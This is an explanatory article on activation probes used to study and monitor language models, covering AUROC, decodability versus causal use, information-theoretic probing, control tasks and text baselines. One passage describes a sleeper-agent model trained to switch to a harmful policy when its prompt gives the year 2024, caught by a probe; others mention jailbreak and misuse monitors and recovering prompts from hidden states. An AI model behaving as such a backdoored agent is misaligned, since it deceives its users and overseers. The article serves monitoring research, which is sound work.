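# Decodability and usefulness of probes: why a high AUROC does not show added information or a causal mechanism

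## What a probe is and what its AUROC measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the internal activations of a neural network. The label might be whether a statement is true, or whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Researchers train probes to find out what information a network carries at each stage of its computation, and AI companies use them as low-compute monitors on the language models they deploy. Both usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and values above 0.9 are common.

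A high AUROC shows that a small classifier can recover the label from the activations. Two further claims each need their own evidence: that the probe adds to what people could already tell from the model's text and output probabilities, and that the model itself relies on the information the probe picks up.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each token position. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part from a small network that works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of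 networks, describes this as a running sum, in which the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An activation, or hidden state, is that vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 entries. Counting the starting vectors, a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,300 activations, or about 13.5 million numbers. Someone has to choose which of these to give the probe, which usually gets only a small part.

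The choice of token position can affect a probe's accuracy more than the choice of layer. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, trained probes to predict the next move of language models navigating a grid of walls and empty cells. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probes' accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20. But at positions where a separate readout of the activations put high probability on direction words, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.16 higher than at random positions, regardless of layer. A label is therefore decodable at a particular layer and position, and a probe may fail only because it was trained on activations from the wrong ones.

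### Training a linear probe

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline method as training a logistic regression on the activations of one layer, using a labelled dataset. In a small experiment, Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, looked for a signal that separates true from false answers in three open models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

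Aiersilan first collected activations using prompts from four datasets. Each prompt had a correct and a wrong answer. Aiersilan ran every prompt and answer through the model once and, at each layer, kept only the activation at the last token of the answer. The model's weights stayed frozen throughout the experiment.

The labels came with the datasets: 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, in almost equal numbers, with at most 400 items per dataset. (The model did not write these answers. The probe separates true from false text that the model has read, which is not quite the same as catching the model's own errors.)

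Next comes the fitting. A logistic regression gives each entry of the activation a weight, adds up the weighted entries and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Training adjusts w and b so that p is near 1 for the positive examples and near 0 for the negative ones, with a penalty that grows steeply as p approaches the wrong label. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along it. This makes the probe linear and is why researchers speak of a "truth direction" in a model.

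Last, the experimenter scores held-out data, which are examples not used in the fitting. This step is necessary because a logistic regression with far more adjustable numbers than training items can usually separate those items perfectly, whatever their labels. Aiersilan's probe for Llama had 4,097 adjustable numbers and 280 training items. Aiersilan split each dataset 70:10:20 into training, validation and test items. On the test items, the linear probe at the best layer reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000, depending on the model and the dataset.

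Held-out examples should also not be near-copies of the training examples. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built multi-step arithmetic problems, each with a clean version and versions containing one wrong intermediate result. A random split can put versions of the same problem in both the training and test sets, so they repeated the test with all versions of each held-out problem kept out of training. Their probe still detected the corrupted versions.

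### Where probing came from and who uses it

The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of an image recognition network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they measured. No layer can add information about the photograph that was not in the pixels, so a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract that information, which improves with depth.

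Language researchers were doing much the same in those years with grammatical properties such as parts of speech and tense. Belinkov (2021) reviewed that work in *Probing Classifiers* and asked whether a probe score of, say, 87.8 is high or low, and whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

Since about 2025, much of the interest in probes has moved to monitoring. A deployed model computes its activations anyway, so adding a probe barely changes the cost of running it, whereas a second language model that reads every conversation can double that cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now runs similar misuse probes in Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as a possible first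 filter against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Some of the newest probes are nonlinear. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one at Reflection AI with about 350,000 parameters. It keeps a memory of the conversation so far and updates its score at every token.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

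The AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. It equals the share of all positive-negative pairs that the probe puts in the right order, counting ties the same way.

Suppose a probe scores three positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negatives at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs:

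| | Negative at 0.8 | Negative at 0.3 | Negative at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive at 0.9 | right | right | right |
| Positive at 0.7 | wrong | right | right |
| Positive at 0.4 | wrong | right | right |

Seven of the nine are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

The "area" in the name is the area under a curve, which gives the same result. The curve plots the share of positives above an alarm threshold against the share of negatives above it, as the threshold falls from above every score. In the example, the curve rises to 1/3 when the threshold passes 0.9, moves right by 1/3 at 0.8, rises to 2/3 at 0.7 and to 1 at 0.4, and then stays at 1 as it moves right to the end. The area under it is 1/3 × (1/3 + 1 + 1), which is again 7/9.

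Real test sets work the same way but have more pairs. Aiersilan holds out a fifth of a 400-item dataset for testing, which gives about 40 true and 40 false answers, or about 1,600 true-false pairs. The lowest linear-probe AUROC, 0.904, means that the probe ranked about 150 of those pairs in the wrong order.

### What the number leaves out

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its risk estimates were divided by 100, no patient would seem to need major surgery, but the AUROC would not change. The AUROC therefore does not measure calibration. Of the cases that a well-calibrated predictor scores at 0.7, about 70% turn out positive. Probes can rank cases well and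 still be poorly calibrated. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) applied probes to Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations in which a lot is at stake for someone, and according to a post of the same title, these probes consistently underestimated the stakes relative to the labels. That does little harm if the scores only decide which conversations to look at first, but it matters if somebody reads them as probabilities.

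An AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold at which to raise an alarm. With the six scores above, a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three positives and a threshold of 0.35 catches all three, with one false alarm in either case. On larger datasets, catching more positives usually means more false alarms, and the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For the tumour model, a common recommendation is to perform extensive surgery when the estimated risk of malignancy is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for every malignant tumour treated. That threshold can't be derived from the model's AUROC of 0.91, and Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful.

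People who build monitors for deployment tend to fix a false-alarm rate and report the share of positive cases the probe catches at that rate. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the positives are. If we copied each of the three negatives a thousand times, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but the threshold of 0.35 would now produce a thousand false alarms along with its three true positives.

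Finally, a probe's AUROC does not depend on how well other predictors do. A probe can score 0.95 whether the best alternative scores 0.55 or 0.96, so the alternatives have to be measured separately. Even then, the comparison can mislead. Aiersilan also tested detectors that sample several answers from the model and measure how much they disagree, and none scored above 0.541. But these detectors were given only the prompt, not the answer they were supposed to judge, and Aiersilan attributes their low scores to this. Their large gap to the probe is therefore little evidence about whether a detector that reads the answer would do as well as the probe.

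### Three claims that one number has to carry

When a paper reports that a probe reached 0.98, readers may take away any of the following:

- The label is decodable: a classifier can predict it from the activations, on held-out data.
- The probe adds information to what we already have, such as the prompt, the response and the token probabilities.
- The model uses the information, so that changing it in the activations would change what the model does.

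A high AUROC shows only that the exact label the experimenter chose can be decoded. In five model variants, Goel and colleagues' probe distinguished corrupted arithmetic from clean arithmetic with an AUROC above 0.98. The same probe's AUROC was near chance for predicting which corrupted problems the model would get wrong, even though the two labels seem closely related.

Whether a probe adds information is independent of whether the model uses what the probe reads. A car's odometer, for example, predicts how well the brakes will work, because brakes wear down with distance. The reading adds information for a buyer who has seen only the paintwork, but the brakes don't depend on the odometer, so winding it back would not change the stopping distance. A sensor on the brake pedal predicts very well whether the car is about to slow down, and it measures something the car does use, since the car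 would roll on if the pedal were disconnected. But the sensor adds no information for the driver behind, who can see the brake lights. Either reading could have a high AUROC for its label.

Whether a probe on a language model adds information depends on what information we count as already available. Goel and colleagues compared their probe with six signals computed from the model's token probabilities, and reported that none scored above 0.70 at detecting corruption. The probe adds a great deal compared with those signals. But the wrong number is also in the prompt, where a program that redoes the sums would find it. To determine whether the probe adds information, we need to measure conditional gain, which is how much better a predictor gets when we add the probe's score to the information available without it.

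Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing its activations and observing the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a truth direction in Google's Gemma 2 9B that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, even when the model is instructed to deceive. It looks for the features that drive the model's answers in a separate analysis, because the AUROC would be the same if the later layers ignored that direction.

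Not every use of a probe requires all three claims. Barez and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and to switch to a harmful policy when it gives 2024. The probe direction was the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. Someone who knew the trigger could have searched the prompts for "2024" instead, but the probe would have given a valuable warning to someone who didn't, whether or not the model used that direction.

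## Why activations let a probe read almost any label

Probes succeed on so many labels for two reasons. A network computes its activations from the input and keeps much of the input's information, so most properties of a text can still be recovered from them. The probe is also trained, and with thousands of weights it can learn to compute a label, or memorise it, with little help from the network. Between 2018 and 2020, language researchers built several controls for the probe's own learning. These controls help compare sets of activations, but none compares the probe with a reader of the text.

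### How much of the input survives

Decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most current chatbots, keep the information in a prompt even though they only have to predict the next token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that if training starts from random weights, then with probability one any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token.

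The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. The network's operations are smooth enough that this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that gradient descent can't move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. The guarantee does not cover quantised models, which round their numbers, or weights deliberately chosen to give two prompts the same activation (by giving two tokens the same starting vector, for instance). In billions of comparisons across six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same activation.

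In practice, an attacker who has the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer can recover the prompt. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can try candidates for the first token until the model produces the matching activation, then fix that token and move on to the second. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower variant of this algorithm on the last layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. The original algorithm recovered all 100 prompts they tried it on.

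A linear probe cannot run such a search, and it usually gets one activation rather than all of them, so it will extract far less than the whole prompt. But the properties people want to probe for also make up only a small part of the prompt's information.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory puts a limit on what any probe can find. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. For a yes/no label with equal numbers of each, the uncertainty is 1 bit, so the mutual information lies between 0 and 1. Let X be the input, Y the label and H the activations. Since the network computes H from X alone,

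I(H;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

By the data processing inequality, computing on data can lose information about a label but cannot create any. This holds even for labels about the model itself, such as whether it is about to give a wrong answer, because the frozen weights are part of the fixed function from the prompt X to the activations H. The prompt contains information about such a label only in the sense that an ideal predictor, which in effect has access to the model's computation, could infer the label from the prompt.

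*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) applied the inequality to the language model BERT. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same activations. Then a function exists that turns the activations back into the sentence, and applying the inequality to that function gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(H;Y). The two quantities must therefore be equal, so we know before training any probe that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, on this definition of information, looking for syntax in the activations is "nonsensical", and that a perfect probe would only teach us about language.

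They also concluded that the common preference for simple probes is a mistake. A probe's average loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the activations. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the label, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, whatever its size.

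For part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 deep probes per estimate and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a fastText vector, which is the same for a word in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. The context in BERT's activations therefore removed another 0.16 bits, or about 4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did the same as fastText or slightly worse. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its activation determines which word it belongs to. Even large probes had failed to extract information that was certainly there. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the shortfall to limited training data, and they ended the paper by calling for a proper measure of how easy information is to extract.

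### Information that a limited predictor can use

Such a measure had appeared a few weeks earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of permitted predictors, for example all logistic regressions:

I_V(X → Y) = (lowest average loss in V without X) − (lowest average loss in V with X),

where the loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. If V contains every possible function, this V-information is the same as mutual information. With a smaller V, it can grow through computation.

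*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) concludes that mutual information is the wrong thing for a probe to estimate, and gives two examples against the argument from the data processing inequality. In the first, the data are encrypted documents and the label is each document's topic. Anyone with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so the encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with the topic. But for any realistic text classifier, the usable information is about zero before decryption and high after it. In the second example, every possible sentence has its own number. That number has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's activations do, though nobody would prefer to work with the number.

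A network can help a linear probe by computing new features from its input. Suppose a prompt contains two yes/no facts, coded as +1 and −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the label is whether they agree. The two facts together determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But every weighted sum of the two numbers has an AUROC of 0.5, and the information usable by logistic regression is zero. If some layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the product as a third entry, a linear probe can read the label from that entry, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The product adds no new information and, as *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, such a feature only makes existing information more usable. The same thing happened in Alain and Bengio's image network, where linear probes improved with depth.

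With V-information, probing can still be used to study representations, but every result is relative to V, the chosen family of predictors. When logistic regression can use more information, the network has done computation that logistic regression would otherwise have had to do. The activations may still be no more useful than the prompt to a predictor that can do this computation itself, such as another language model. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reached a similar position by limiting the amount of data from which the predictor learns.

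### A linear probe can fit any labels in training

Place three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, and colour each of them red or blue. Whichever of the eight colourings you choose, a straight line can separate the red points from the blue ones. With four points this can fail: if opposite corners of a square share a colour, no line separates them. (The two agreeing facts above have the same geometry.)

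The general rule is that in d dimensions a linear classifier can separate up to d + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels. General position here means that no point lies in the flat surface that passes through the others, as a third point on a line would. The proof takes a few lines. Write each label as yᵢ = +1 or −1. A linear probe has d weights and a constant, so d + 1 adjustable numbers, and we want

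w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i.

That makes d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. Because the points are in general position, the equations are independent and have a solution for every list of labels. The solution gives positive examples a score of +1 and negative examples a score of −1, which separates them perfectly. With fewer points, there are fewer equations and many solutions.

With 4,096 entries per activation, as in Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe can reach a training AUROC of 1 on 2,000 activations in general position, even if the labels are random.

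Held-out testing exposes this kind of memorisation, because the probe's expected AUROC is 0.5 on new prompts with new coin tosses. Two other problems remain, and the first is selecting the best result from many probes. With 40 positive and 40 negative test items, the AUROC of a probe with no predictive power varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.065. An experimenter who trains probes on 32 layers and reports the best test result would therefore get about 0.63 from random labels if the layers were independent. The actual figure would be somewhat lower because neighbouring layers are similar. Choosing the layer on separate validation data solves this problem.

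Success on held-out data shows that the probe has learned a pattern that carries over to new examples, but not whether the network computed the property and stored it. The activations may contain only simpler information, such as which word is at this position, and the probe may have learned from its training labels how to predict the property from that information.

### Control tasks and selectivity

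*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tried to measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels from activations. The real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in newspaper sentences, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "table" might always be tagged as a preposition. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can do well on held-out data, but only by recognising each word from its activation and remembering its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

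| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored about the same on the real tags. The large nonlinear probe did almost as well on the random tags as on the real ones. In a second task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind scored higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

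Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier for the probe to read there.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that the best solution to such a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that a prompting-based probe got 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, while the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on random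 labels still depends on the representation. That seems right, because a probe can only look up a word's random tag if the activation shows which word it is. The control task therefore measures both the probe's capacity and how clearly the activation encodes word identity, without separating them.

### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the real labels but uses an untrained network. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained recurrent networks with one that had random weights. Probes trained on all the labelled data reached about 94% accuracy in part-of-speech tagging on the random network, only 3 points behind the best trained network. On a harder grammatical task with 1,327 possible tags, they were 8 points behind.

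A random network scrambles its input but does not erase it, and a probe trained on about 50,000 labelled sentences can learn to unscramble enough to predict the labels. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1%, its part-of-speech tagging accuracy fell to about 75% on the random network but still reached 95% on the best of the trained networks. Giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data scored 82%. They also trained probes to name a neighbouring word from an activation. These probes did better on the random network than on any trained one, so training had made the exact words harder to extract even though it made grammar easier to extract.

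A large gap in this control shows that the probe benefits from what the network learned in training, but a small gap may mean only that the probe had enough labels to perform well without that training.

### Counting the effort

Both controls depend on settings the experimenter picks, because a smaller probe or fewer training labels will widen the gap. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that includes the effort needed to reach a probe's accuracy.

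They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both of them then train the same probe on this batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on with larger and larger batches until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits is the description length:

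t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over all later examples. If a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern, the total is small.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe. On ELMo's starting word vectors, which contain no context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags also had the longer description length, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. On the next layer up, the lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. Across ten probe settings for the word vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but their description length was never shorter. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In a second set of experiments, replacing ELMo's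 upper layers with random matrices lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but raised the description length from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, pointed out that a description length still depends on a prior choice of which models count as simple. They recommended training many probes, plotting accuracy against complexity, and comparing the best accuracy at each level of complexity. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels. Neither simplicity nor accuracy is a sensible criterion on its own. With very simple probes, plain word identifiers and even random word vectors almost always beat BERT, because such probes can use little more than the identity of the word. Pursuing only accuracy amounts to building an ordinary part-of-speech tagger.

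Much of the dispute over simple and complex probes comes from people using probes for different purposes. Someone who claims that a model has a "truth direction" needs a linear probe, because the claim is about linear structure. Hewitt and colleagues generalise this by treating the choice of probe family V as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property. Someone who wants an alarm for cyberattacks has no reason to prefer a linear probe, except that it takes less compute and is less likely to overfit. The size of Reflection AI's large nonlinear probe is not a flaw if it catches more attacks.

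### What is left of these controls in 2026

Researchers developed these controls when they mostly probed for grammar, but they still use them. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey presents control tasks and selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's random tags almost unchanged, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes.

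*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict which ones will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To account for this, one control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Selectivity is the probe's AUROC minus the control probe's. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, averaging about 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.26 on Qwen-2.5-7B, so these probes read something beyond position.

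A probe can pass every one of these tests and still add nothing to the text. Imagine a linear probe that flags prompts containing the name of a nerve agent. It could have an AUROC of 0.99 and fail completely on random labels. It could need far fewer examples than a probe on an untrained network, and have a short description length. A search for a list of names would do the same job. The controls can't reveal this, because in all of them the competing predictor also works from activations or word vectors, and none gets to read the prompt. (They are also silent on whether the model needs the property at all.)

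*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model's activations, just before it chooses between several paths in a small artificial world, reveal where a path it is about to reject would have led. On a sealed test set, the probe's accuracy was 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline that had only the text and the model's choice. A follow-up analysis found that a probe that identified the chosen path could sometimes get the rejected one by elimination. Sion then built matched pairs of worlds in which the choice and the labels of the options no longer revealed the answer. In the main condition, accuracy was 0.521, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

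## Baselines that show what was already known without the activations

Finding out whether a list of names does as well as the nerve-agent probe requires writing the list and scoring it on the same prompts. The table shows the usual baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest, though the order depends on the label. For example, sampling ten answers from a model is a strong baseline for a probe that predicts factual errors, but not a useful one for a probe that flags toxic prompts.

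| Baseline | What goes in | What beating it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies | The labels alone | The probe only learned which class is more common | Everything about the text |
| Length and metadata | Number of tokens, source, date, topic | The probe only reads how long a text is or where it comes from | The words |
| Bag-of-words or TF-IDF | Counts of words or short phrases | Typical vocabulary gives the label away | Word order, context, meaning |
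| Sentence embedding | One vector for the whole text, from a separate network | Topic and general meaning give the label away | Details and facts that this network misses |
| Language model as reader | The full text | That reader could tell from the text | A better reader, and the monitored model's own outputs |
| Token probabilities and entropy | The probabilities behind the model's tokens | The model's hesitation gives the label away | Signals that appear only across several answers |
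| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same prompt | Unstable answers give the label away | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Stated confidence | The model's reply when asked how sure it is | The model would tell us if we asked | Better questions, or training the model to answer them |
| Existing probe | The same activations | An older, simpler probe does just as well | Whether either probe adds anything to the text |

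An existing probe is the right comparison for a new kind of probe, even though the existing probe uses the activations and so isn't strictly a baseline.

### Frequencies, length and vocabulary

Class frequencies matter most when a paper reports accuracy. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse a question or give a wrong answer. Llama 3.2 3B refused so often that always guessing "refusal" was right 91.9% of the time, so the probe's 95.8% accuracy was a gain of only 3.9 percentage points. AUROC avoids this problem because a detector that gives every item the same label scores exactly 0.50, as *HalluScan* (2026) notes for its majority-class baseline.

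However, frequencies can still affect AUROC when a dataset pools groups with different rates. Kazei's questions fall into three categories, and Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the well-known ones, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of those about events after its training data ends. These counts imply that a predictor given only a question's category would reach an AUROC of 0.68 for correctness.

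Response length is a strong signal of factual errors because models often write more when they make things up. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which examines models that describe chest X-rays, a logistic regression on length alone predicted invented findings with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and two facts about the query raised this to 0.858. On narrow questions with short answers, length did no better than chance (0.449).

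Answer length can also match methods that use activations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Eigenscore, which measures how much a model's activations vary across ten sampled answers. On Mistral 7B, Eigenscore averaged 0.694 over three question-answering datasets, and the length of a single answer averaged 0.693. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.89 on that model and 0.83 on Llama-3.1-8B, so it may measure little besides length. On Llama, the length of one answer scored lower than Eigenscore (0.671 against 0.747), but the spread of lengths across the ten answers scored about the same (0.751).

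TF-IDF counts how often each word occurs in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. A logistic regression on these weighted counts is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with words in place of activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fits four text-only baselines for predicting whether a prompt is unsafe, using single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. It then compares the probes with the strongest baseline, the character classifier.

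Vocabulary alone predicts some labels much better than others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for TF-IDF on toxicity and jailbreak detection, where slurs and stock attack phrases account for most of the performance. On sentiment, its activation-based method reached 0.97, 13 points above TF-IDF, presumably because phrases like "not bad at all" are hard to judge by counting words. The usefulness of vocabulary can also vary between labels within one dataset. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes recognised the type of each reasoning step better overall than the strongest word-count classifier in all three models. The exception was steps that break a problem into parts, which models tend to introduce with stock phrases.

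### Readers of the text and the model's own outputs

A language model that reads the text is a much stronger baseline than a word count. It can even predict labels about the monitored model itself, such as whether that model will answer correctly. People often expect probes to have an advantage on these labels because an outside reader has no access to the model's knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on exam questions. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a stronger model is better at recognising them.

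*Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes the same comparison with activations. It trains one probe on activations from the model that answers the question and another on activations from a different model given the same question. Whatever the second probe can predict must come from public features of the question, such as its topic. Only what the first probe predicts beyond that can come from something private to the answering model, such as whether it recalled a fact.

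The model's output probabilities are closely related to a probe. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) spells this out for models that read clinical notes of cancer patients and answer POSITIVE or NEGATIVE. The last layer gives each possible answer a score by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the log-odds between the two answers are approximately

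log(P_NEG / P_POS) ≈ u · h, with u = w_NEG − w_POS,

where h is the activation and w_NEG and w_POS are the model's fixed output weights for the two words. A probe on the same activation replaces u with a direction fitted to recorded outcomes. If it does better, the model's activations may contain information that its answer does not express, but the probe has also seen labelled outcomes from this particular dataset and the model's answer has not. A fairer baseline would get labels too, for instance through a small classifier trained on several statistics of the token probabilities.

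Token probabilities don't reveal a mistake when the model assigns the wrong answer a high probability. When Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B who was president of the United States from 1909 to 1913, the output was Theodore Roosevelt instead of Taft, with an average token probability of about 0.95. Comparing repeated samples doesn't help either if every sample gives Roosevelt.

Asking the model how sure it is takes little effort, but papers often dismiss the result too quickly. *LLM Microscope* (2025) predicted correctness from the activations at the first output token with about 75% accuracy, and concluded that prompting is of little use because the replies are poorly calibrated. But a poorly calibrated score can still rank answers well, and the labels used to train a probe could also be used to recalibrate the score.

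Whether a probe looks valuable can depend on which of these baselines it is compared with. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning about logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. But on 1,164 further questions, two stronger baselines did about as well as the probe. One combined token confidence with simple facts about the question, and the other was a language model fine-tuned to read the same tokens. Once several answers to a question were finished, the probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how far those answers agreed, when the task was to decide which answers to withhold. The probe does pick up more than question difficulty, because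 between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. But the fine-tuned language model did this about as well on the second set of questions.

### Giving the baseline the same chances

The baseline should have access to every token that could have influenced the activations. An activation at the end of a response depends on the whole prompt and response, so a baseline that uses only the prompt is at a disadvantage, as were Aiersilan's sampling-based detectors. Kirin found a less obvious case in an earlier version of the logic test, which compared length and token confidence with a probe on the activations just before the line marked as the final answer. In 56% of the answers, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by that point. The activations reflected that conclusion, but the baseline had no access to the text that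 stated it.

A text baseline should also get the same training labels and tuning as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF reached 0.904 on toxicity with about 5,000 labelled texts but only 0.836 with 500. A text classifier has to learn from its labels which words matter, whereas a probe starts from activations in which related words already have similar representations. With few labels, a probe can therefore score higher because it learns from fewer examples, even if the text contains all the information it uses.

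Both predictors need the same train/test split, because near-copies that appear in both the training and test data can inflate either score, as happened in Kirin's earlier work. Testing on the same items also makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually easy test set raises both scores and much of that increase cancels in the difference.

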